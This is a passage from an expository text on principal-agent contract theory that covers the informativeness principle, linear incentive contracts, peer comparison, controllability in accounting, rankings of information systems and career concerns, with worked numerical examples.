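Few employers would write such a contract, and an agent who could hide or destroy output would defeat it. If he produced 4 units, he would throw away 2 and collect the higher wage. Holmström notes that if agents can do this, as Robert Innes assumed in 1990, only schedules that never fall with output are worth considering. Without that assumption, theory restricts the shape of pay very little. Pay cannot fall with output at every level, because the agent would then do better by slacking, but it can rise over some ranges of output and fall over others.

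### A risk-averse principal

So far output has mattered only as evidence, but a risk-averse principal, as noted earlier, also wants the agent to share the risk in her profits. If V is her utility from what remains of output x after she has paid the agent, the rule becomes

V′(x − w)/u′(w) = λ + μz

Without the incentive term μz, the condition reduces to Borch's rule for sharing risk, which Stole uses as his benchmark. Under that rule, the ratio of the principal's marginal utility to the agent's is the same in every outcome. The incentive term raises this ratio for favorable evidence about the agent's effort and lowers it for unfavorable evidence.

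If both parties have logarithmic utility, the solution is simple:

w = x (λ + μz)/(1 + λ + μz)

The agent's share of output depends only on z. Suppose that λ + μz is 0.25 for records A and B, and that output is 150 with A and 100 with B. The agent's share is a fifth in both cases, so he earns 30 after A and 20 after B, although the two records are equally good evidence of effort.

### Why the rule does not explain linear pay

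Many real contracts are linear. Factory workers earn a fixed rate per piece, salespeople a fixed percentage of sales, and sharecroppers a fixed share of the harvest. Hart and Holmström point out that sharecropping contracts are almost always linear, although the risks of farming vary greatly from place to place.

The wage rule cannot explain this, because it fits almost any shape of pay. Hart and Holmström show why by changing the revenue attached to each outcome while keeping the probabilities the same. Suppose that the call-centre records correspond to revenue of 210.5 for A and B, 116.4 for C and 11.2 for D. The best contract is then a 10% commission. If the same records instead correspond to revenue of 110, 100 and 10, the best wages are still 21.05, 11.64 and 1.12. But pay now rises by about 0.12 per unit of revenue between 10 and 100, and by about 0.94 per unit between 100 and 110.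 Changing the revenue amounts doesn't change their value as evidence of effort, so the rule gives no reason to expect pay to rise in a straight line with revenue.

Holmström's 1979 article gives an example in which pay is a curved function of output. A repairer's output x is the time until a machine breaks down, which follows an exponential distribution whose average equals his effort. Because effort is continuous, a measure of how the probability of x responds to small changes in effort replaces z. With a form of square-root utility, the best pay in Holmström's numerical case is (1/4 + x/2)². The repairer gets 0.06 if the machine fails at once, 0.25 if it lasts for the average time of 0.5, and 1.56 if it lasts for 2. Holmström adds that other examples produce concave, linear or two-peaked schedules.

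*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) explains linear pay by giving the agent more choices. Instead of choosing his effort once, as in the basic model, the agent works over many periods and can adjust his effort as he sees how he is doing.

Suppose a salesperson is employed for ten days and makes at most one sale a day. The chance of a sale is 0.6 if he works that day and 0.4 if he slacks. If he must choose at the start between working every day and slacking every day, the z-value of s sales is 1 − 1.5^(10 − 2s). That is −4.06 for three sales, −1.25 for four, 0.91 for eight and 0.96 for nine. The step from three to four is more than fifty times as large as the step from eight to nine, so a contract that followed z would reward a fourth sale heavily and a ninth hardly at all.

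Such a contract fails if the salesperson can see his own tally. If he has made eight sales after nine days, he has almost no reason to work on the tenth day. Sales targets cause a similar problem. Holmström describes a salesperson who has met his monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, and so pushes his remaining sales into the next month. He cites studies by Paul Healy and Paul Oyer as evidence that such gaming is common.

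A fixed bonus per sale avoids the problem because the reward for one more sale is always the same. Holmström and Milgrom prove that it is also the cheapest contract if the agent has constant absolute risk aversion and effort costs him money. Under these conditions, his past earnings don't affect how he weighs today's risk. Stole's version of the proof uses this fact to work backward from the last day to the first. The cheapest way to motivate the agent on the last day is the same whatever happened before, so it doesn't change the problem on the day before, and the same holds for each earlier day. If effort costs the salesperson 0.1 a day and r is 1, the bonus is about 0.51 per sale, slightly above the 0.50 that would motivate someone indifferent to risk.

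Total pay is then a base amount plus 0.51 times the number of sales, regardless of when the sales occur. A run of days without sales might suggest a spell of slacking, but Hart and Holmström argue that information about timing has no value because the parties have no conflict over when the agent works, only over how much. On their account, ignoring the dates is therefore consistent with the principle that pay should use all the information about effort.

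When there are more than two possible events, pay is linear in the number of times each one occurs. Stole warns that this differs from being linear in profit, although applied economists often treat the two as the same. An agent may be paid a different amount for three days with a profit of 50 each than for one day with 150 and two with nothing.

The distinction disappears in the continuous version of the model, in which the agent continuously controls the average rate at which profit grows while small random shocks push it up and down. The best contract is then linear in final profit. The principal can solve the problem as if the agent chose the average of a normal distribution once and she could offer only linear pay. The share of profit that the agent should get is

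1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where σ² is the variance of profit and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. If rσ²c″ is 1, the agent gets half of each extra unit of profit, and if the variance is three times as large he gets a quarter. Economists use this model widely because the formula is so simple.

The proof assumes a stable environment, the special utility function, and an agent who can adjust his effort as he goes. If he had to commit to all his effort at the start, the best contract would be nonlinear again. But other reasons for linear pay don't depend on these assumptions. Stole observes that if sharecroppers can trade crops among themselves, they can get round any contract that pays more per unit at some levels of output than at others. Holmström also cites Gabriel Carroll (2015), who showed that linear contracts can give the principal the best guaranteed result when she knows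 little about what else the agent could do.

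## Adding signals and comparing workers with their peers

So far the principal has worked with one record a month. She could also ask a supervisor to listen to calls, check the phone system's fault log, or look at how other workers did in the same month. She can use the informativeness principle to decide which of these should affect pay. Let x be the data she already uses and y an extra signal. Holmström proved in 1979 that adding y improves the contract exactly when the likelihood ratio of the pair (x, y) varies with y for a given x.

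An extra signal splits each record into finer ones. A group's z-value is the average of its members' z-values under high effort, so the finer z-values must average to the old one. The signal is informative if at least one finer record has a different z-value from the record it came from.

### Signals that add only risk

The averaging argument that showed pay depends only on the z-value also proves that pay should not depend on uninformative signals. Basing pay on such a signal would be like basing it on a coin toss, which adds risk without increasing effort.

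In accident insurance, the insurer is the principal, and the policyholder's effort is the care he takes to prevent a break-in. Suppose a break-in has probability 0.05 if he takes care and 0.10 if he doesn't, and that his care has no effect on how much the burglars steal. Every loss, large or small, is then twice as likely without care, so it has a z-value of −1. A year without a break-in has a z-value of about 0.05.

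With only two z-values, the contract needs only two outcomes for the policyholder. He should bear the same amount, a deductible, after any break-in, and a risk-neutral insurer should pay the rest. A policy that made him bear a tenth of every loss could also motivate him to take care, but it would cost more because his burden would vary with what the burglars happened to find.

If care also makes losses smaller, the size of a loss is evidence of how careful the policyholder was, and the policyholder should usually bear more of a larger loss. Holmström contrasts this reasoning with Kenneth Arrow's earlier explanation of deductibles, which does not involve hidden effort. In Arrow's account, deductibles can arise because insurers add a markup to the premium.

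### Why even a noisy signal helps

The other half of Holmström's proof shows that a very noisy signal can do more good than harm, even though it adds randomness to a risk-averse agent's pay.

Suppose a supervisor listens to a few calls after record C and writes a good or a bad note. A hard-working agent gets a good note 50% of the time, and a slacking agent 40% of the time.

| Record and note | f_H | f_L | z |
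|---|---|---|---|
| C, good note | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| C, bad note | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.8 |

The best contract without the note gives the worker utility 3.41 after C. Suppose we raise this by a small amount ε if the note is good and lower it by ε if the note is bad. A hard-working worker gets the two notes equally often, so his expected utility stays the same. A slacking worker gets more bad notes than good ones, so his expected utility falls by (0.18 − 0.12)ε = 0.06ε, and the advantage of working hard grows by the same amount.

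The change also adds risk, which raises the average wage the principal has to pay by 0.2ε² under square-root utility. If ε is 0.1, the advantage of working hard grows by 0.006 and the average wage by 0.002. The principal can then narrow other pay differences until the advantage is back to 1. The multiplier μ is about 2.35, so this saves her about 0.014, about seven times the cost of the extra risk.

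The saving is proportional to ε and the cost to ε², so for a small enough ε the saving is larger, however weak the signal. The cost is small at first because the old contract did not vary with the note, and an agent who bears no risk from a source barely minds a tiny amount of it. Holmström applies the same argument to any informative signal by dividing its values into a more and a less favorable set. He then shows that the principal can pass part of her gain to the agent, which makes both better off. He credits Frøystein Gjesdal with first using the argument, for signals independent of output.

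Unlike the averaging argument, the proof also holds for agents whose utility is not separable in pay and effort. It applies to supervision too. If a supervisor's impressions are independent of output, they are informative whenever their distribution depends at all on effort, so even casual supervision has some value.

### How much a signal is worth

With the note, the best contract pays 20.94 for A or B, 1.25 for D, and, for C, 14.21 with a good note and 9.48 without one. The average wage falls from 17.176 to 17.152. If the note were weaker, so that a slacking agent got a good one 49% of the time instead of 40%, the gap between a working and a slacking agent's chances of a good note would shrink to a tenth of its size, and the saving to about a hundredth. Listening to calls would then almost certainly cost more than it saved.

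Holmström acknowledged this limit. He wrote that his theorem "says nothing about how valuable y is", and it assumes that the principal can collect the signal and write it into the contract free of charge. A signal can save at most the whole agency cost, which is about 1.18 in the call centre.

The result can also fail if the principal may use only simple contracts. Suppose the payroll system allows just two amounts. Without the note, the best such contract pays 19.36 for A, B or C and 0.16 for D, which costs 17.44 on average. With the note, the principal could move C with a bad note into the lower group, but the average wage would rise to 17.47, so under this restriction the note is worthless even though it is informative. A minimum payment can also make an informative signal worthless, if the signal only separates records for which the worker already gets the minimum.

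These limits matter because the theorem, read literally, predicts the overly complicated contracts that Hart and Holmström objected to. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, points out that there are bound to be many informative variables in practice. Holmström saw some support for the prediction in the detailed provisions for strikes, accidents and natural disasters in contracts between separate firms. He also noted that a principal can usually gain something from a yes-or-no version of a signal, such as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", and suggested that this helps explain why these ratings are common.

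### Evidence about luck

A signal can be valuable even if the agent has no influence on it. Suppose the phone system breaks down in 5% of months, whatever the worker does, and that a month with a breakdown always ends in record D. The fault log then splits D in two:

| Record and fault log | f_H | f_L | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, breakdown | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D, no breakdown | 0.05 | 0.30 | −5 |

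After a breakdown, D gives no information about effort, and the best contract pays the neutral wage of 16. Without a breakdown, D is much stronger evidence of slacking than before, and the worker gets 0.37. The other payments move closer together, to 18.83 for A or B and 13.40 for C, because the threat of low pay after D now provides more of the incentive. The average wage falls to 16.68. The log saves about 0.50 a month, roughly twenty times as much as the supervisor's note, although the note depends on effort and breakdowns do not.

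In his Nobel lecture, Holmström explains that a signal can be informative about effort either directly or through what it shows about luck, and the same test covers both. His 1979 example of evidence about luck is sharecropping. If a natural disaster destroys the crop, the harvest is no longer evidence about the farm workers' effort, and they should bear no more of the loss than their normal share of risk.

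The call centre needs to check the log only after D, because a breakdown always leads to that record. If the agent works hard, D occurs in one month in ten. Holmström recommends such selective inspection more generally. A principal who investigates only when output is bad still gets an informative signal and pays for far fewer investigations, but she doesn't learn what an investigation would have shown after good results. Checking at random has similar advantages, especially if the check is precise.

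His main worked example extends the case of the machine repairer from the previous section, whose effort makes the machine last 0.5 on average and whose best pay is (1/4 + x/2)² if it runs for a time x. Now add a part that he can't influence, which also lasts 0.5 on average, and suppose the machine stops as soon as anything fails. Holmström's formulas give the following pay for the same effort:

| What the principal learns | Pay | Pay if the machine stops at 0.25 |
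|---|---|---|
| Only when the machine stopped | (2x)² | 0.25 |
| The repairer's own part failed | x² | 0.06 |
| The outside part failed | (x + 1/2)² | 0.56 |

If the outside part fails at time 0.25, the repairer earns what he would have earned if his own part had failed at 0.75. Parts do not age under the exponential distribution, so if his part is still running at 0.25, it will last another 0.5 on average. The contract is fair in the sense that it pays him as if his part had lasted for its expected time.

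Without the outside part, the agency cost is 0.0625. The outside part raises it to 0.25 if the principal can't tell what failed, and to 0.125 if she can. Learning the cause therefore halves the agency cost, but the cost stays above 0.0625 because a machine that stops early for an unrelated reason gives the principal less evidence about the repairer.

### Peers who share the same luck

Often the principal has no fault log but does have other workers who faced the same conditions. Suppose two workers each produce 1 if they work hard and 0 if they slack, plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Of this variance, 0.8 comes from shared luck, such as the state of the market, and 0.2 from each worker's own luck, so the two outputs have a correlation of 0.8.

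The principal wants both to work hard, and each expects the other to do so. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two outputs exceed 1, the average for a hard-working agent. If both work hard, the joint density is proportional to

exp(−(d₁² − 1.6 d₁d₂ + d₂²)/0.72)

where 0.72 is 2(1 − 0.8²). Completing the square gives

d₁² − 1.6 d₁d₂ + d₂² = (d₁ − 0.8 d₂)² + 0.36 d₂²

If the first worker slacks, his average output falls by 1, so d₁ + 1 replaces d₁ in the density. The term 0.36 d₂² stays the same and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Writing s for d₁ − 0.8 d₂, we get

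z = 1 − e^(−(2s + 1)/0.72)

The z-value therefore depends on the two outputs only through the worker's own output minus 0.8 times his peer's. One more unit of his effort still raises this difference by 1, but the variance of its noise is only 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

Comparing a worker with a peer can reverse the meaning of a result. Taken alone, an output of 0 has a z-value of −0.65. If the peer also produced 0, the z-value rises to 0.57, and the poor result is evidence of hard work in a bad market. If the peer produced 1, the z-value falls to −3.01.

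The weight is 0.8 rather than 1 because the peer's output also contains his own luck. Subtracting the peer's full output would leave a variance of 0.4 instead of 0.36. If the correlation were below 0.5, subtracting the full output would be worse than ignoring the peer, but the best weight, which here equals the correlation, would still help a little. With ten peers, the principal can use their average, in which individual luck mostly cancels out. This lowers the variance to 0.22, close to the 0.2 that comes from the worker's own luck and that no comparison can remove.

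Less noise allows stronger incentives. In the linear model of the previous section, an agent gets half of each extra unit of output if rσ²c″ is 1. If a comparison with one peer cuts the variance to 36% of its original value, his share rises to about 74%, yet his pay is less risky than before.

If the workers' luck is independent, the peer's output has the same probability whether or not the first worker slacks, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Basing the first worker's pay on it would only add risk. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition among workers is useful only for the information it yields. A prize for the best salesperson of the month may well make people work harder, but if their luck is unrelated, paying each for his own sales can get the same effort for less.

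Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, show that comparison can also call for the opposite of competition. In their model each worker's project succeeds or fails. Their measure of how well a payment motivates, which they call incentive efficiency, is the z-value under another name. Suppose effort raises a worker's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. Shared luck adds 0.1 to the probability that both succeed and to the probability that both fail, and opposed luck subtracts 0.1 from each. The z-values are as follows:

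| Own result, peer's result | Shared luck | Independent luck | Opposed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Success, success | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Failure, failure | −0.31 | −0.50 | −1.33 |
| Failure, success | −0.86 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

A worker should earn more when his peer fails if the same luck affects both of them. If luck that helps one hurts the other, the peer's success should raise his pay instead. For example, an ice-cream seller should earn more when an umbrella seller does well, since good umbrella sales suggest that the weather was bad for ice cream. Joint rewards also make sense if a worker's effort helps his peer succeed, because the peer's success is then direct evidence of that effort.

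Many organisations compare workers only by rank, for example when they award a promotion. By the informativeness principle, a ranking wastes information because it ignores how far apart the workers were. Fleckinger and his co-authors show that if the principal often mistakes poor results for good ones, a contest can still beat contracts that pay each worker only for his own results. Such mistakes matter less when she only has to decide who did better.

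Peers can collude when their pay depends on comparison, a problem that does not arise with a fault log. In an example of Glover's, effort costs each of two managers 1, and the cheapest contract pays a manager 10 if he succeeds and the other fails. If both work, each wins the bonus with probability 0.1, so the expected payment of 1 just covers his effort. If both shirk, each still wins with probability 0.1 but makes no effort, so both are better off, and neither gains by working while the other shirks. Glover's simplest remedy is to double the bonus, which makes working the better choice whatever the other manager does.

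He also finds an exception to the informativeness principle when the principal can audit each manager's effort separately. The audit of one manager contains no information about the other's effort, so under the principle it should not affect the other's pay. But if the principal has to rule out joint shirking, the cheapest contract that makes working the better choice in every case pays a manager more when the audit suggests that his colleague shirked. The exception arises because the principle assumes that it is enough for each manager to want to work if the other does.

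### The controllability principle

The controllability principle, a traditional rule in accounting, seems to forbid much of this. It holds that a manager's evaluation should depend only on matters within his control. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes David Solomons, who in 1965 thought it "almost a self-evident proposition" that the appraisal of a division's managers should ignore matters outside the division's control. It also notes that firms often break the rule, for example by holding division managers responsible for capacity costs that they can't influence.

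Holmström argues that pay should depend on the most informative performance measure available, rather than only on what the worker controls. Output already contains luck, so anything correlated with that luck can help filter it out. The worker controls neither the fault log nor his peer's output, but using either in his contract lowers the cost of motivating him. A contract that ignores a phone breakdown penalizes him for lost output he couldn't prevent.

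Rick Antle and Joel Demski proposed a refinement in 1988 that Glover calls conditional controllability. A measure is conditionally controllable if its probabilities depend on the agent's effort, given everything else in the contract. Phone breakdowns occur in 5% of months whatever the worker does. But among months that end in D, a breakdown is the cause half the time if he works hard and one time in seven if he slacks, so breakdowns are conditionally controllable.

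The traditional rule also includes some measures that respond to effort but are useless. The policyholder's care lowers the expected amount that burglars steal, yet his contract should not depend on the size of a loss. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2017), in *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement*, give numerical examples from production in which measures of an intermediate task, such as preparing items for final assembly, can be informative about a worker's actions without being useful for evaluating him.

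Defenders of the traditional rule have a point about behavior that the model leaves out. According to Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*, accounting researchers argue that measures managers can't control reduce their motivation and cause stress. The school also describes a survey of 432 managers, and the researchers who conducted it argue that a lack of control can have positive effects as well.

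The corrected principle has had its widest influence in the debate over executive pay, where economists have also tested it most. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried used it to argue that chief executives should not profit from a booming economy and should be paid for results relative to other firms. Holmström agrees in many cases but warns against removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. These executives do not control the price of oil, but they decide how much to invest when it changes, and pay that ignored the price would distort those decisions.

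## What the spread of z-values says about the cost of incentives

With square-root utility, the principal can compare measurement systems without working out the best contract under each. If no floor on pay gets in the way, she needs only the variance of the z-values. The best contract gives the agent utility U + c + cz/Var_H(z), and his pay is the square of this. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Average utility is U + c and its variance is c²/Var_H(z), so

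E_H[w] = (U + c)² + c²/Var_H(z)

The first term is the wage needed if effort were visible, and the second is the agency cost. In the call centre the variance is 0.85, so pay averages 16 + 1/0.85, or 17.18. If the records did not distinguish C from D, both would have a z-value of −1.17, the variance would fall to 0.583, and average pay would rise to 17.71.

The variance of z matters because a contract that gets the agent to work must make the covariance between his utility and z at least c. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviation of his utility must be at least c divided by that of z. The best contract reaches this minimum. More widely spread z-values lower the minimum and so allow steadier pay. In the call centre, it is 1.08 with four records and 1.31 with C and D merged.

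The agency cost rises with the square of c, so making a task twice as unpleasant quadruples the extra cost of motivating the agent. The agent's outside utility U does not affect the agency cost.

The formula gives the value of the signals from the previous section directly:

| What the principal records | Var_H(z) | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only "A or B" and "C or D" | 0.583 | 1.71 |
| The four records | 0.850 | 1.18 |
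| The records and a supervisor's note after C | 0.868 | 1.15 |
| The records and the fault log | 1.475 | 0.68 |
| The records, the note and the fault log | 1.493 | 0.67 |

The note saves 0.024 a month without the fault log and 0.008 with it. The agency cost is proportional to one over the variance of z, so the same increase in variance saves less when the existing data already make the variance high.

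The principal can also use the formula to decide when the supervisor should listen to calls. Suppose a note would be as informative after any record as it is after C. Each note then adds to the variance in proportion to the square of the record's likelihood ratio, because the ratios multiply. If the supervisor listened only after A or B, this would happen in seven months out of ten and save 0.010 a month. Listening only after C would happen in two months out of ten and save 0.024 a month, and listening only after D would happen in one month out of ten and save 0.064 a month. In this example, the principal saves the most by following Holmström's advice to investigate bad results.

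The formula fails if it requires a utility that no payment can give. Suppose the call centre judged the worker on two months together, with one payment at the end and c still equal to 1. The variance of z would be 2.42, but the worker's utility after two D records would have to be −0.64, and √w cannot be negative. With pay set to zero in that case, the agency cost would be higher than the formula's 0.41.

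For other smooth utility functions, the agency cost is about ½kc²/Var_H(z) when c is small, where k measures how fast the cost of an extra unit of utility rises as the agent's utility rises. For square-root utility, k is 2 and the approximation is exact. For logarithmic utility, k equals the wage. So when c is small, the system with the highest variance minimizes the agency cost for agents with quite different attitudes to risk. For larger c, the cost also depends on the rest of the distribution of z.

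### Kim's criterion

Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a ranking of information systems that does not depend on the agent's utility function. One system is better than another if its z-values are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning they are more dispersed around the same average, which for z is always zero. Splitting "C or D" into its two records produces such a spread. Months that had a z-value of −1.17 now have −0.5 two times in three and −2.5 one time in three, which still averages −1.17.

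The simplest proof that a spread in z-values lowers the cost of incentives for every risk-averse agent treats the multipliers λ and μ as prices. At these prices, a unit of utility given to the agent after a record with z-value z is worth s = λ + μz to the principal. If she could choose the payment w for each record separately, she would maximize s·u(w) − w. The maximum value is G(s).

For any fixed payment w, s·u(w) − w is a straight line in s. G(s) is the highest of these lines at each s, so G is convex. The average of a convex function rises when its argument becomes more spread out, so spreading out the z-values raises E_H[G(λ + μz)].

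Any contract that satisfies both constraints costs at least

λ(U + c) + μc − E_H[G(λ + μz)]

whatever nonnegative prices one picks. The reason is that the constraints can only be slack in the agent's favor, and no payment does better than G(s). At the right prices this lower bound equals the cost of the best contract. A spread of the z-values lowers the bound at every pair of prices, and therefore lowers the highest bound, which is the cost.

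With square-root utility, G(s) is s²/4. Its average depends on the z-values only through their variance, and maximising the bound over λ and μ reproduces the cost formula above. With logarithmic utility, G(s) is s ln s − s, which gives more weight to very low values of s, and its average depends on more than the variance of the z-values.

This proof follows Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* (2002). They work with continuous effort, so they also need the first-order approach to be valid.

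Kim's result is that agency costs fall as the likelihood ratio becomes more spread out. The direction is easy to get wrong because spread usually suggests risk, and risk is costly. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) reverse the result in the introduction to *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, writing that agency costs increase with the spread, but they state it correctly in a later proposition.

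Fluet and Demougin (2001), in *Ranking of information systems in agency models*, gave an equivalent condition in terms of how sensitive a cumulative distribution is to the agent's effort. With two effort levels, the same idea can be expressed through false alarms, which are the hard-working agent's months that the principal flags by mistake. Suppose she flags the months with the lowest z-values. If she flags D, she catches 35% of a slacker's months and flags 10% of a hard worker's. If C and D are merged and she still wants to flag only 10% of a hard worker's months, she has to pick a third of the "C or D" months at random, and she catches only 22% of a slacker's. One system ranks above another if it catches at least as large a share of a slacker's months at every rate of false alarms.

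### Why the ranking matches Blackwell's when there are two effort levels

In the Blackwell order, an older ranking from statistics named after David Blackwell, one source of information ranks above another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The noise must not depend on the unknown, which here is effort.

Suppose the call centre replaced its monthly record with a customer survey that comes out "good" 60% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% if he slacks. Although the survey isn't based on the record, the principal could reproduce these probabilities from the record by reporting "good" with probability 27/35 after A or B and 1/5 after C or D. A hard-working agent would then get a good report with probability 0.7 × 27/35 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a slacking agent with probability 0.35 × 27/35 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.4, as in the survey.

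Any contract based on the survey therefore has an equivalent based on the record and a lottery. The principal can then remove the lottery, by the averaging argument, and save money. If she can have only one of the two, she should choose the record whatever the worker's attitude to risk. With square-root utility the survey has a variance of only 0.167 and the average wage would be 22. (If she could have both, the survey might still be worth adding.)

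Adding noise to a record always averages z-values, so a source that ranks higher in the Blackwell order has more widely spread z-values. With two effort levels, the reverse also holds. If system T has more widely spread z-values than system S, we can randomly draw an S-value from each T-value so that the T-values behind each S-value average to it. The draw gives S the right probabilities under high effort. It also gives the right probabilities under low effort, because these are the high-effort probabilities multiplied by 1 − z, and the z-values average correctly. These are the only two sets of probabilities that must match, so S is T plus noise.

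Kim found that his criterion ranks more pairs of systems than Blackwell's theorem does when there are more than two effort levels. Blackwell's theorem then requires the noise to reproduce the probabilities at every effort level, whereas with continuous effort Kim's criterion involves only small departures from the level the principal wants. Dewatripont and colleagues describe the difference for measures that equal effort plus random error. If one measure's errors are normally distributed, another measure, however small its errors, can rank above it in the Blackwell order only if those errors are also normal. Kim's criterion can rank the two without this restriction. Chen and Xia have since worked out rankings for settings with many effort levels.

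### Systems that cannot be ranked

Many pairs of systems are not ranked by either criterion. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) gives an example in which a firm gets a noisy report on whether a project succeeded. The fullest report has four grades, "strong yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "strong no". Strong and weak grades are equally common. Strong grades are correct 80% of the time and weak grades 60%.

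The firm could simplify this report by dropping the strength, leaving a yes or no that is correct 70% of the time. It could also leave the weak grades blank. Half the reports would then be blank, and the rest would be correct 80% of the time. Both are worse than the full report, but neither can be produced from the other, because the yes-or-no report always provides some evidence and the report with blanks sometimes provides stronger evidence.

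In Xia's example the worker needs a utility gain of 2 from the right outcome, pay cannot fall below zero, and the firm does not have to pay more to keep him. The firm's expected payments are as follows:

| Worker's utility | Yes or no, 70% correct | Blank half the time, otherwise 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| w (risk neutral) | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| √w | 17.50 | 17.78 |

When the worker is risk-neutral, the firm pays only after the best evidence, so it wants that evidence to be as strong as possible. The worker with square-root utility dislikes a large bonus that he gets only 40% of the time, so it costs less to motivate him with a smaller one that he gets 70% of the time. Without a binding pay floor, the report with blanks would be cheaper for him too, because its z-values have the higher variance (1.13 against 0.76).

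The agent's utility function can determine which measure makes incentives cheaper, even when there is no floor on pay. Suppose the call centre can track either commendations or complaints. An agent earns a commendation in 30% of months if he works hard and 10% if he slacks. He receives a complaint in 30% of months if he works hard and 50% if he slacks. A commendation has a z-value of 0.67 and its absence −0.29, while a complaint has a z-value of −0.67 and its absence 0.29. The two sets of z-values are mirror images with equal variances, so neither can be a spread of the other.

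The next table compares three workers who would each accept a fixed wage of 16 if effort were visible. Each worker's c is measured on his own utility scale, so wages can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Worker's utility | c | Average pay, commendations | Average pay, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln w | 0.2 | 17.96 | 17.50 |
| √w | 0.5 | 17.31 | 17.31 |
| w^(3/4) | 2 | 17.08 | 17.42 |

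A contract based on commendations gives the worker a large gain in utility three months in ten, and one based on complaints gives him a large loss three months in ten. A large gain is expensive for the principal when the worker has logarithmic utility, because he must be paid about 32 in a month with a commendation and only 11.85 in a month without one. The worker in the last row minds risk less, and the money needed to compensate him for it falls as he gets better off, so the principal does better to give him a large gain than a large loss.

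Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné found the same pattern in audits. They compared auditing good results with auditing bad results equally often, when effort is continuous and the audit's findings are independent of the results. For small changes in effort, the evidence from the result and the evidence from the audit add instead of multiplying. The variance of the z-value then depends on how often the principal audits, not on which results she audits, so Kim's criterion cannot rank two policies with the same audit frequency.

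Whether the principal should audit good or bad results depends on the agent's relative risk aversion, which measures how much he dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of his pay. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, 1/2 for square-root utility and 1/4 for w^(3/4). If it is constant and above 1/2, the principal should audit bad results, and the audit makes the agent worse off on average. If it is constant and below 1/2, she should audit good results, and the audit works as a reward. At exactly 1/2, only the frequency of audits matters. She should audit more often when audits are cheaper, and less often when her ordinary data are more informative about effort.

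With the call centre's two effort levels, the likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply, so the square-root case is no longer neutral and favours investigating bad results. That is why listening after D saved the most. This extra reason to investigate bad results gets stronger as the difference between the effort levels grows.

### Career concerns

Better information never raises the agency cost if the principal can write it into an enforceable contract, because she could always leave it out. It can raise the cost when something other than a contract determines the reward.

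Many people work hard to impress future employers. In a model that Holmström introduced in 1982, a manager gets a fixed wage today, and tomorrow's wage equals what employers then believe her talent to be. Nobody knows her talent at the start, including the manager herself. Her output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers allow for the effort they expect from her and attribute part of the remainder to talent. If talent and luck are normally distributed with variances T and N, each extra unit of effort raises tomorrow's wage by

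T / (T + N)

If the variances of talent and luck are both 1, she gains half a unit of pay from an extra unit of effort. If employers then get information about luck, such as the state of the market, that halves its remaining variance, her gain rises to 1/1.5, or two thirds. If they instead get aptitude test results that halve the remaining variance of talent, her gain falls to 0.5/1.5, or one third, because employers who already know more about her talent give less weight to her output.

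If a contract paid her for effort, both pieces of information would be equally useful. Talent is another source of noise when detecting effort, and either piece of information reduces the variance of the noise from 2 to 1.5. The aptitude test would therefore help a principal with an enforceable contract, but it weakens incentives that come from reputation.

Dewatripont and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two covariances, both involving the counterpart of z for small changes in effort. Under a contract, the incentive is the covariance of this measure with the agent's utility from pay, which the principal can make large by shaping pay. With career concerns, it is the covariance of the measure with talent, which employers' beliefs determine. When talent is normally distributed and adds to effort, the incentive is the variance of talent times the variance of the measure. In that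 case the measure affects the incentive only through its variance, as in the formula for square-root utility.

Their general rule is that adding a signal to what employers already see strengthens incentives if effort pushes the signal in the direction that employers read as a sign of talent, and weakens them if effort pushes it the other way. In one of their examples, employers see how worn a manager's machine is and take a machine in good condition as a sign of skill. Because hard work wears out the machine, the manager works less in order to look talented.

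Coarser information can also increase effort. In one example, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and her grade equals her talent, plus 1 if she works. Her payoff is the talent employers expect her to have, minus, say, 0.5 if she works.

If employers see the exact grade, they can work out her talent unless the grade is 1, which could come from a student of talent 0 who worked or one of talent 1 who did not. Suppose employers expect her not to work. Working then changes their view only if her talent is 0, in which case they believe it is 1. Her expected gain from working is therefore 1/3, which is less than 0.5, so she does not work.

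Now suppose employers learn only whether the grade is at least 1. If she works, she is certain to pass, and employers who expect her to work value her at the average talent of 2. If she does not work, she fails with probability 1/3, which reveals that her talent is 0, so her average reward is 4/3. Working gains her 2/3, which is worth the effort. The pass mark gives her more to gain from working because employers value a student who just passes as highly as the most talented.

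The example depends on the large gap between talents of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues also prove that exact grades produce more effort than pass-or-fail grades when talent and luck both follow log-concave distributions, such as the normal. Pass-or-fail grading therefore produces more effort only when the distribution of talent is unusual, whereas an aptitude test does harm even in the standard normal model.

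### A principal who keeps the results to herself

Better information can also hurt the principal if only she sees it. Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, studies a principal who monitors an agent privately and reports the result. Because nobody can check, she will report honestly only if every report leaves her equally well off. This rules out bonuses, since she would claim not to have seen the good performance. She can motivate the agent only by firing him after bad reports, which hurts him without benefiting her.

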